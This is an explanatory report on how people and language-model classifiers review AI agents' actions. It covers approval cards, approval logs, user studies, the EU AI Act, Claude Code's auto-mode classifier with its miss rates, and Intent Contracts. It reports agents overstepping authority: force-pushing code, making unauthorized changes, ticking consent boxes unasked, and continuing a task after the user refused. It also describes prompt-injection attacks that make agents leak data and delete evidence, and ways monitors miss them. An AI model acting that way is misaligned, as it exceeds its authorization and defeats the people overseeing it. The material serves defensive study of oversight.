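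Masking hides part of a value. It works well for access keys, because a reviewer can't judge a key by reading it. The card in OpenClaw already hides secrets. The card should still show that something is hidden, because an email with the key silently removed looks harmless. A label such as "1 access key hidden" gives the reviewer a reason to refuse.

Masking an account number is riskier because two accounts can have the same last four digits. The mediator can reduce this risk by comparing the full number with earlier payments and showing whether the payee is new. Masking a whole message can make reviewers refuse harmless requests. When language models reviewed cards with placeholders instead of message text, they cited the placeholder in 88 of their 103 refusals of harmless requests.

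With disclosure on request, the reviewer first sees the recipients and a short inventory, such as "names 14 customers", and can open the full text if something looks wrong. The mediator records who opened it. This exposes less data than showing every email in full, but reviewers may not open the text when they should. The mediator could require them to open it when a recipient is new. The inventory also has to be accurate. If the mediator failed to detect the passwords in the report, the reviewer would have no reason to look further.

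The third option is to choose a reviewer who is already allowed to read the report, such as the user or a colleague on the same team. This is the best option to try first because nothing has to be removed from the card. However, approval is delayed if nobody suitable is awake, and a company may want an outside reviewer because its own staff could be involved in wrongdoing.

The company could also divide the review, so that the outside firm approves the recipients and the user approves the text. Both would sign the same digest. But some leaks are visible only to someone who sees the recipient and the text together. The firm may approve an accountant's address and the user may approve a report with customer names, even though the accountant has no right to those names. At least one reviewer therefore has to see what kind of data is going to whom.

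### Keeping and deleting approval records

Surapani and colleagues argue that people must be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a person and contest them afterwards. This requires keeping records, and records detailed enough to settle a dispute are also valuable to thieves.

Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes a sample log that stores an identifier, the decision, who made it, the time and an optional reason. The log contains little private data as long as nobody writes any in the reason field. But it doesn't show what the person approved, so an investigator would also need the stored call.

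Pending requests also need protection. The guide allows approvals to wait for months or longer, and its sample program keeps the pending list in the agent program's stored state so that the list survives a lost connection. Each entry has fields for an amount, a description and the requester's name. In a system with private emails, the mediator should store this list where the agent can't read it, show each reviewer only their own requests, and delete the text of expired requests.

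Once a request is decided, the mediator can split its record in two. A small permanent part holds the decision, the time, the approver, the digest and the signature. The descriptor, which contains the addresses and the text, goes into separate encrypted storage with a deletion date. This also suits a hash-chained log like the gateway's, where each entry depends on the one before it so that nobody can alter an old entry undetected. Deleting an email's text from such a log would break the chain, so keeping the descriptor outside the log lets the mediator delete it later.

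The digest that remains after the mediator deletes the descriptor can still reveal private information. If the only unknown in a payment record is a nine-digit account number, a computer can test all billion possibilities against the digest within minutes. The mediator can prevent this by adding a long random value to the descriptor before computing the digest, and later deleting that value with the rest of the descriptor.

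Once the descriptor is deleted, nobody can redraw the card, and the receipt proves only that the user's device signed a certain digest. The system should therefore keep the descriptor for as long as someone could reasonably dispute the action, which will usually be longer for a payment than for a routine email. Only people who handle disputes should be able to open it, and the log should record each time they do. The agent should have no access, even through a general tool for searching company files. The same limits must cover backups and error reports, which may contain copies of the card. SUDP doesn't protect these copies, because Yu and colleagues exclude logs, usage data and crash reports from its security properties.

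## What human reviewers notice and miss

A complete, genuine and private approval card protects the user only if the reviewer notices when it shows something wrong. Few experiments have put real approval cards in front of people. The closest is the 80-person ledger study, in which reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best display. Most of the other evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking an agent's code or working with an agent that an attacker has manipulated.

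### What practitioners say they check

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some look for particular details, with 32% checking the file named in the request and 25% checking the command or title.

Some 77% of respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These habits are sensible, but they work only if the danger looks unusual. The weekly report's blind copy does not, because it arrives inside a routine request that the user expects.

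People may also overrate their understanding of agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex's new approach respected the refusals.

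These answers are all self-reports, so they don't show what people catch. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect that the true share is higher.

### Finding a mistake that nothing points to

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Several had noticed that their checking had lapsed only after something went visibly wrong. One began verifying again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Another said that a long exchange with an agent can involve little thought if the user only types "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

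The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit or test it, or question the agent, before handing it over. They also had to run automatic checks, which the instructions described as covering only basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the checks, and in the last two it had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem.

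One silent defect was in a program that added up a customer's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

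| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Almost all participants checked something, so the main problem was what they checked. Some asked the agent to check its own code without naming a risk. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. Similarly, a reviewer of the weekly report could carefully reread the subject line and the manager's address but never check who else would receive the email.

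Confidence was a poor guide to success. When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. These ratings didn't work for comparing different people, because people can use the scale differently.

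Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither device reliably predicted whether someone would find the defect. Typing was a more useful sign. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. A system that measures attention by counting clicks and keystrokes could mistake careful reading for inattention, since a careful reader may produce very few.

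Successful tasks took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. The difference overstates the extra time that checking takes, because the time for successful tasks also includes repairing the code.

The study probably overstates human reviewers' ability in one respect. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and participants saw their results after the first round, which led at least one of them to look for traps. In daily work most actions are harmless, so reviewers have less reason to search for defects. On the other hand, an approval card with four fields is much easier to inspect than a Python function. Difficulty mattered a great deal even within the study, where success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

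### When someone turns the agent against its user

An attacker who manipulates an agent may want the user not to notice. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 303 paid participants, most of them well educated and used to working with AI, would notice such manipulation. Each completed three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, the participant had to choose the best job applicant, but hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking. In another, a malicious email made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

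The researchers assigned each participant one of three warnings. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | How often participants noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts the user when the output is suspicious | 25.0% |

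The paper presents 8.6% as a share of participants, but this and its other two percentages seem to be shares of tasks. The methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, while the results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. No whole number of people out of 183 comes to 8.6%. Each person did three tasks, however, and 47 of 549 tasks is 8.6%. The other two percentages also match whole numbers of tasks. The share of people who noticed at least one attack could therefore be higher than the reported rates.

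Even so, people missed most of the attacks. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's concentration on the task. Only 24% of those who received the opening notice remembered seeing it. But inattention can't explain every miss. If an agent has deleted the evidence of an email, a person can't find it by reading the chat more carefully. A mediator that held the email and displayed its recipient would give that person something to notice, but none of the three warnings did this.

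The 25% for the interrupting alert may include participants who repeated its warning that something might be wrong instead of reporting a problem they had found. Participants were also asked after the work was done, so the figures don't show how many would have stopped the action.

Participants rated the medical task as the most serious but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. The researchers describe this as a gap between awareness and action, but they collected the severity ratings after the tasks, so the ratings can't show that participants were aware of the danger while they worked.

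With the opening notice, technical professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks (14 of 207 tasks) and other users noticed 9.6% (33 of 342). The researchers call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. In the programming study, by contrast, self-rated beginners fixed two of 12 silent defects and advanced programmers fixed eight of 14. Those numbers are small too, but it makes sense that skill would help more with faulty code than with an instruction hidden in a document.

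### Watching an agent use a screen

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied a more ordinary kind of manipulation: dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a fee that appears only at the end. They built tasks around 16 types of dark pattern and compared people working alone, an agent working alone, and people who supervised the agent and could take control at any time.

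People failed because they followed habits and took mental shortcuts, while agents failed because they tended to put finishing the task first. For example, an agent based on GPT-4o that had to subscribe to a content creator mistook agreeing to personalised advertising for a required step and ticked the box without asking the user.

Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of these patterns, but the teams still fell for some. It also made the work more demanding and left users with limited control. Supervisors experienced attentional tunnelling, concentrating on one part of the situation and overlooking the rest. For instance, someone who follows an agent's cursor to the "Subscribe" button may not look at the boxes above it. Agents newer than the 2025 ones in the study may recognise more of these patterns, but supervisors' attention will be just as limited.

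The study also exposes a gap in action-by-action approval. If a harmful box is already ticked, the agent can leave it alone, so the mediator has no separate action to hold. The user can notice the box only when the agent submits the form, so the approval card for that step has to list every setting the form will send, including those the agent never touched.

### Automation bias

Psychologists described these problems long before language models. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on people who work with automated systems such as cockpit aids. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a system reports or recommends in place of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error:

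- An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it.
- A commission error occurs when a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Some participants in the programming study handed over faulty code because the automatic checks had passed, which is close to an omission error. The five cases in which people accepted the code despite having the evidence in front of them look more like commission errors, although some of those participants may have misunderstood the output.

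The review also covers complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Most users of agents are in this situation, since they hand over a task so that they can do something else. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

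Automation bias differs from the habituation that repeated prompts cause. A reviewer who sees only one card a week can still accept a wrong recommendation because the agent has usually been right. Showing fewer cards may therefore reduce fatigue without reducing automation bias.

### Loss of practice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem with human review grows over time. It starts from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice but must still take over in the rare, difficult cases that require the most skill.

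The paper applies this to agents, arguing in three steps that "oversight degrades the overseer". First, nobody can test an agent in advance on everything it might do, so people have to supervise it while it runs. Second, supervisors need knowledge of the task and the habit of questioning what they see, and they maintain both by doing the work themselves. Third, delegating the work removes that practice.

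Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed all of it. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder.

Some of the evidence for the loss of skill itself is indirect. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. One of the 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". Advanced programmers did better in that study, which also suggests that losing skill would matter.

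In the same study, participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, which offers little support for the claim that using agents makes people worse at checking them. With only 36 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A better test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure how many errors they catch, with one group continuing to do part of the work by hand.

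Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to think that supervising agents is harder, but it doesn't settle whether reviewers lose skill while doing it.

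### Which remedies have evidence behind them

| Remedy | Evidence from people working with agents |
|---|---|
| Warnings that interrupt the user | People noticed something in 25% of tasks, compared with 8.6% after a single notice |
| Feedback on one's own mistakes | People fixed 51% of silent defects after feedback and 28% before it, but there was no group without feedback |
| Training through simulated attacks | People reported that they would be more careful |
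| Required reasons | Proposed |
| Test cases placed in the queue | Proposed |
| Breaks, rotation and regular work without AI | Proposed |

**Specific warnings.** Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and make the problem easy to verify. "AI can make mistakes" does neither. With "This email has a second recipient you have never written to", the reviewer knows what to check and can confirm it in a few seconds. The mediator can produce such a warning from the call without guessing why the agent made it. An alert about suspicious output, like the one in the experiment, depends on a detector, and people would learn to dismiss it if there were too many false alarms.

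In the programming study, participants did better in the second round, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The gain remained after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. It may have come from the feedback, from practice, or from participants suspecting that the tasks contained traps.

Any effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most a hint of a decline. If the effect does fade this quickly, a yearly training course would do little to help reviewers day to day.

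Li and colleagues propose using their manipulated tasks to train users, as a flight simulator trains pilots. Over 90% of one group of participants said they would be more cautious afterwards, though the paper describes this group once as people who perceived a risk and once as people whom the agent had deceived. In either case, the figure reflects what participants said they would do, not a measured improvement. Mittal and colleagues found that users who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible did. This fits the idea that people learn from exposure, but it is also based on opinions.

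Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to make reviewers think before approving an action. The first has reviewers record their own view of the right decision before they see the agent's recommendation, which prevents the recommendation from becoming the starting point for their judgment. The second shows them a question, such as what assumption the approval rests on, when the stakes are high.

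For the weekly report, the reviewer could enter the expected recipients before the card opens. The mediator would then compare the entry with the call and highlight collector@example.test as unexpected. A free-text box is easier to build but easier to defeat, because the reviewer can type "looks fine" every time.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related measures in 2021 with people who received advice from an AI, and found that the measures can reduce over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same work as initial evidence that users may like such systems less. None of the studies described here tested a requirement to give reasons when approving an agent's actions.

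If a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and takes 20 seconds to write a reason, requiring one for every request adds almost 17 minutes a day, while requiring one for only the five most consequential requests adds less than two. Twenty seconds is also substantial compared with the decision itself, which took a median of about 33 seconds with the ledger. Requiring a reason for every request would probably produce the stock answers that the policy was meant to prevent.

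**Test cases in the queue.** An organisation can directly measure whether reviewers detect errors by planting requests that contain a known error, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. If a reviewer approves one, the organisation can suggest a break, move the reviewer to other work or offer retraining. The mediator must mark planted requests internally and refuse to run them even after a valid approval. Reviewers should know that planted requests exist, because discovering one unexpectedly may damage their trust in the channel.

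Measuring one reviewer's miss rate with planted requests takes a long time. If one request in 100 is planted and a reviewer sees 50 a day, it takes 40 working days to collect 20 results. Even then, a reviewer who missed four of the 20 could plausibly have a true miss rate from about 6% to 44%. An organisation would learn more by combining results across reviewers and comparing card designs or times of day. Planting more requests would speed this up, but it would also use more of the attention that the scheme is supposed to protect.

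**Workload and incentives.** The remaining proposals address reviewers' working conditions more than the interface. They include limiting session length, having reviewers practice regularly without AI, and barring anyone who benefits from the result from approving it. A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. A later deadline might have changed that decision, but a better approval card would not have.

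Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring reviewers, for instance by tracking whether they spend less time on each request while approving just as many. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may change their behavior just to improve their numbers. For example, a reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave a request open and look elsewhere.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

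The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but one that emails a weekly report is not high-risk merely because it is an agent.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to do the following:

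- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene or stop the system

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

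These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

An approval click covers only part of the list in Article 14. It lets the overseer refuse an action, but it doesn't help anyone understand the system, detect an anomaly or interpret the output. In the recruitment task from the experiment by Li and colleagues, a CV contained a hidden instruction. A manager who saw only the agent's ranking and an "Accept" button could formally refuse the ranking, but would have no evidence for deciding whether to. If the screen also showed the hidden text, the hiring criteria and the reason for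 each rank, the manager could exercise real oversight by checking them before clicking.

A provider could fairly argue that the Act requires a system people *can* oversee, without promising that they will always succeed. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and on automation bias it asks only that overseers remain aware of it, which may not help much if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias. But the Act also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". A provider would struggle to argue that its design met this requirement if its own trials showed that trained reviewers approved most planted errors, and a deployer who gave those reviewers ten seconds per case would have trouble with Article 26.

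The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, requiring at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Verification is stricter than approval because each person has to examine the match, not just consent to the next step.

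## Language models as reviewers

Some developers now have a second language model approve an agent's actions, because human reviewers miss so much, get tired and slow the work down. In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. For those users, an automated reviewer adds review where there was none. Business users who adopted automated approval also completed about 25% more code changes, although early adopters may differ from other users in other ways.

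The announcement also compares the testers in the dangerous-command experiment described earlier with a model that judged the same commands. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the model blocked 937 (89%). The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

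The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The company that sells the model ran the comparison, and its announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands that each side refused in this study. That number matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the model is better than an inattentive person at spotting obvious danger, but it doesn't show how the model compares with a careful engineer.

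### Filtering, advising and deciding

A reviewing model can do three different jobs. With the weekly report, they differ mainly in what happens when the model overlooks the blind copy:

| Job | What the model does | If it overlooks the blind copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Refuses clearly harmful requests and passes the rest to the user | The user still sees the card and can refuse |
| Adviser | Adds its opinion to the user's card | The user can refuse, but may take the lack of a warning as reassurance |
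| Sole reviewer | Approves or refuses without asking the user | The email goes out |

A filter belongs in the first row only if it can't approve anything. Many developers also want it to approve routine requests so that the user sees fewer prompts. The filter is then the only reviewer of the requests it approves, even if a person reviews the rest.

When a language model only advises, a person still makes the decision but may defer to the model too readily, which is known as automation bias. As with an agent's own recommendation, the mediator could withhold the advice until the user has answered, then ask again if the answer and the advice differ.

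### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode makes a model the sole reviewer of most consequential actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. With some exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

1. The program applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let dangerous commands avoid review.
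2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the working folder.
3. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, to a separate model called the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.

The classifier is Claude Sonnet 5 by default. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple look-ups) and the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md. The program removes tool results, such as the contents of web pages, so that hostile text in them can't reach the classifier directly.

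The default rules block actions such as running downloaded code, sending sensitive data outside, changing production systems, deleting cloud storage in bulk and disabling security tests. A user can lift some blocks in conversation, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch. Users can also forbid an action in conversation, but a permanent rule is safer because the restriction may disappear when the program shortens a long session.

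A person still gets a prompt in several situations:

- A rule set by the user or the organisation requires one.
- A tool is marked as needing the user's own answer.
- The agent wants to read a file outside its working folders for the first time.
- The classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session.

In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. The program also blocks an action when the classifier fails to return a verdict.

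### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic's detailed error rates are for an earlier version of the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. The first stage made a quick yes-or-no decision and erred toward blocking. The second reasoned in writing, but only about actions the first had flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
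| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most false alarms but let more than twice as many dangerous actions through. There were only 52 examples of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out harm that nobody noticed.

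In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push.

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench, a set of tests based on such unclear requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises their results for 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones (20%). The classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that reached it, which implies that an earlier step had already let through 51 of the 115.

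The 17% miss rate was measured on ordinary work and the 81% rate on requests designed to be ambiguous, so the two results don't contradict each other. The gap shows how much the miss rate depends on how clearly users word their requests.

Later tests covered deliberate attacks. Apollo Research shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without permission checks.

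In the same test, attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time when it used its automatic reviewer. That is a reduction of about 70%, though the two modes may differ in other ways. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Fifteen models and two views of the same action

A reviewing model also depends on an accurate description of the action. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 34 requests: 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that might look suspicious. They chose the newest text models available on the day of testing, usually an expensive one and a cheaper one from each vendor.

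Each model received every request in three forms: the agent's narration alone, the trusted card with the agent's explanation in a marked box, and the card without the explanation. It judged each form once at the least random setting and three times with more randomness. The test produced 6,120 decisions and cost $8.48 in model provider fees.

| Result | Narration | Trusted card with explanation |
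|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Attacks refused, lowest and highest model | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless requests refused, lowest and highest model | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.39 |

The source of the description mattered more than the choice of model. The weakest model refused 90% of attacks when given the card, while the best model refused only 52% when given the narration. Removing the explanation made almost no difference.

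Models never caught an extra recipient, a false description or hidden padding from the narration, because it contained no sign of them, but they always caught these on the card. They caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike letters even from the narration, because the agent repeated the suspicious address. The hardest attacks to catch on the card replaced one value with another plausible one, and models refused 88% of those.

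The rise in refusals of harmless actions came mostly from the placeholders that stood in for real reports and messages. Without the refusals that cited a placeholder, the rate would be 0.02, and the remaining refusals all concerned a single payment memo that mentioned an earlier credit. Placeholders can't explain the success against attacks, because the models would still have refused 92% of them if every refusal that cited a placeholder had counted as a miss.

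If 990 of 1,000 requests were harmless, a reviewer would wrongly refuse about 158 of them at a rate of 0.16 and about 20 at a rate of 0.02. Real message text might bring the rate close to 0.02, but only a test could confirm that.

These results don't show how well people would judge the same cards. The models judged each request separately, with the user's task beside it, and had no other work to do. A person may see the card on a phone in the middle of other work, after approving dozens of harmless requests. Most of the test requests were attacks, unlike in daily use. In the ledger study described earlier, people who saw the exact arguments still approved 43% of unsafe requests. The tasks were different, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the models' 0.98, but it is a good reason not to expect people to score as high.

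### Keeping untrusted text away from the reviewer

A reviewer model that reads the same web page or email as the agent can be misled by the same planted instruction. For example, a message in the user's inbox might claim that the company has approved collector@example.test as an archive. If the agent then adds the address, a reviewer that reads the message for context finds an apparent reason to approve the action. Input isolation prevents this by giving the reviewer only material from sources the attacker can't write to.

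AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* applies this principle to the step that decides how risky a request is. It warns that this decision can't rely on a language model exposed to the same untrusted content. Fixed rules should make the decision, and a model's assessment can be an extra input that the rules check again. Under such a rule, a person would have to approve the new recipient in the weekly report even if a model had classified the email as safe.

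Auto mode restricts the classifier's input but still lets the classifier decide which actions to block. Anthropic removes tool results from the input, and also removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed more overeager actions when both were included. It missed the fewest when the user's messages were removed too, but then it blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

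Isolation also removes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found that ID in a search result or made it up. The isolation is also incomplete. The tool call itself can contain text that the agent copied from a hostile page, and a stranger may have written the CLAUDE.md file in a project downloaded from the internet.

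### Intent Contracts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, go further and take the tools away from the main agent. A strong model plans the work and reads all tool output, but a smaller, trusted model writes every call. Each step works as follows:

1. The planner submits a contract with a goal of at most 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits such as the folders that may change.
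2. Ordinary code checks that the user really wrote the quoted words and that the limits don't exceed what the system allows.
3. The trusted model receives the user's messages, the contract and a ledger of its earlier calls, which code maintains. It receives no project instructions and no text from tool output.
4. It writes at most one tool call, covering only what the user's words support. Afterwards it learns how much output the call produced and its exit code, which normally indicates success or failure.
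5. The planner reads the full output and proposes the next contract.

If the planner proposed sending the weekly report to both addresses, the trusted model could send it to the manager alone. A reviewer that can only approve or refuse would have to block the whole email. Wang and colleagues tested this difference by having the planner add a harmless task that the user hadn't requested. The system completed the user's own task in 27 of 30 runs with contracts, and in 16 of 30 with a reviewer that saw the planner's command, goal and quotation. It didn't carry out the extra task in either setup.

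Contracts didn't reduce unauthorized actions, however. The researchers ran 96 AmPermBench requests after adding a sentence to explain one unclear term:

| Arrangement | Runs completed safely | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with tools | 21 | 14 |
| Reviewer sees the command | 32 | 25 |
| Reviewer sees the command, goal and quotation | 19 | 18 |
| Intent Contracts | 35 | 29 |

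The arrangements differed mainly in how often they changed anything. In 40% to 49% of the runs where they made changes, they changed something they shouldn't have, with no clear difference between arrangements. Telling the trusted model to decline when unsure made almost no difference, with 30 unauthorized runs instead of 29. Contracts were also slow, taking a median of 210 seconds per run, compared with 74 for the reviewer that saw only the command.

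The contracts did leave a clear record. Each of the 181 changed objects was named in the contract for that change, so an investigator could compare the named objects with the user's request. The tests used a cooperative planner and no planted instructions, so they don't show whether the design resists attacks.

### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A second model adds protection only if it catches the mistakes the agent actually makes:

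P(harmful action runs) = P(agent proposes it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent proposed it).

Suppose 2% of the actions an agent proposes are harmful. If the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful ones, 0.2% of all proposed actions are harmful and get through. If the reviewer tends to misunderstand the same requests as the agent and so misses half, that share is 1%. Measuring the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks can't show which of these cases applies.

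The risk seems greatest when the same model both acts and reviews. Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode can use the session's model as the classifier if the default one is unavailable. The agent in the AmPermBench test of auto mode was Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's description of the earlier version says that its classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6. Shared misunderstandings may therefore have contributed to the 81%, but the test can't separate their effect from that of the requests' difficulty.

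Choosing a reviewer from another company won't solve the whole problem. Wang and colleagues used models from different developers, GPT-6.1-terra as the planner and GLM-5.3-Flash as the trusted model, and the wrong changes continued. The trusted model couldn't check a request such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx" because it had no information about who owned each job. The mediator could use trusted code to look up each job's owner and give the reviewer the result. The reviewer would then not have to rely on the agent's reading of the request, and it would still see no untrusted text.

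### Whether a model's approval can count as a person's

Microsoft's ADR 0030, as Kodathala and colleagues describe it, lets a model advise on a stage reserved for a person but not complete it. Developers who favour automation reply that a person who clicks "approve" without reading provides human approval in name only. The figures from Anthropic's experiment give this objection some support.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic's experiment measured which reviewers notice dangerous commands, but an organisation may require a person for other reasons, such as having a finance manager take responsibility for a payment. A model that catches more errors than the manager still has no authority over the company's money. It can screen the payment before the manager approves or refuses it.

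Auto mode keeps this distinction in some cases. The classifier can't answer on the user's behalf when a tool requires the user's own response, or when the organisation has reserved approval of a connected service for a person. For high-risk systems in the European Union, Article 14 calls for human oversight, so a model's approval wouldn't be enough on its own.

When a model approves an action, the log should include the model's version, the input it received, the rules it applied and who allowed it to decide, along with the details AWS recommends logging, such as the reviewer's identity and the decision. If the entry said only "approved", someone could later blame a user who never saw the request.

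A model can't be held responsible for a wrong approval, so people or companies have to be. A user who deliberately turns on automatic approval accepts some of the risk. A user whose program changed its default is less responsible than that, while an administrator who chose the setting for a whole company is more responsible. The developer is responsible for the default and for reporting error rates honestly. If a company used auto mode for payroll changes despite the advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand, it could hardly blame only the classifier. Contracts and law may divide the costs differently, so a company should decide who is responsible for each type of action before it lets a model approve any.
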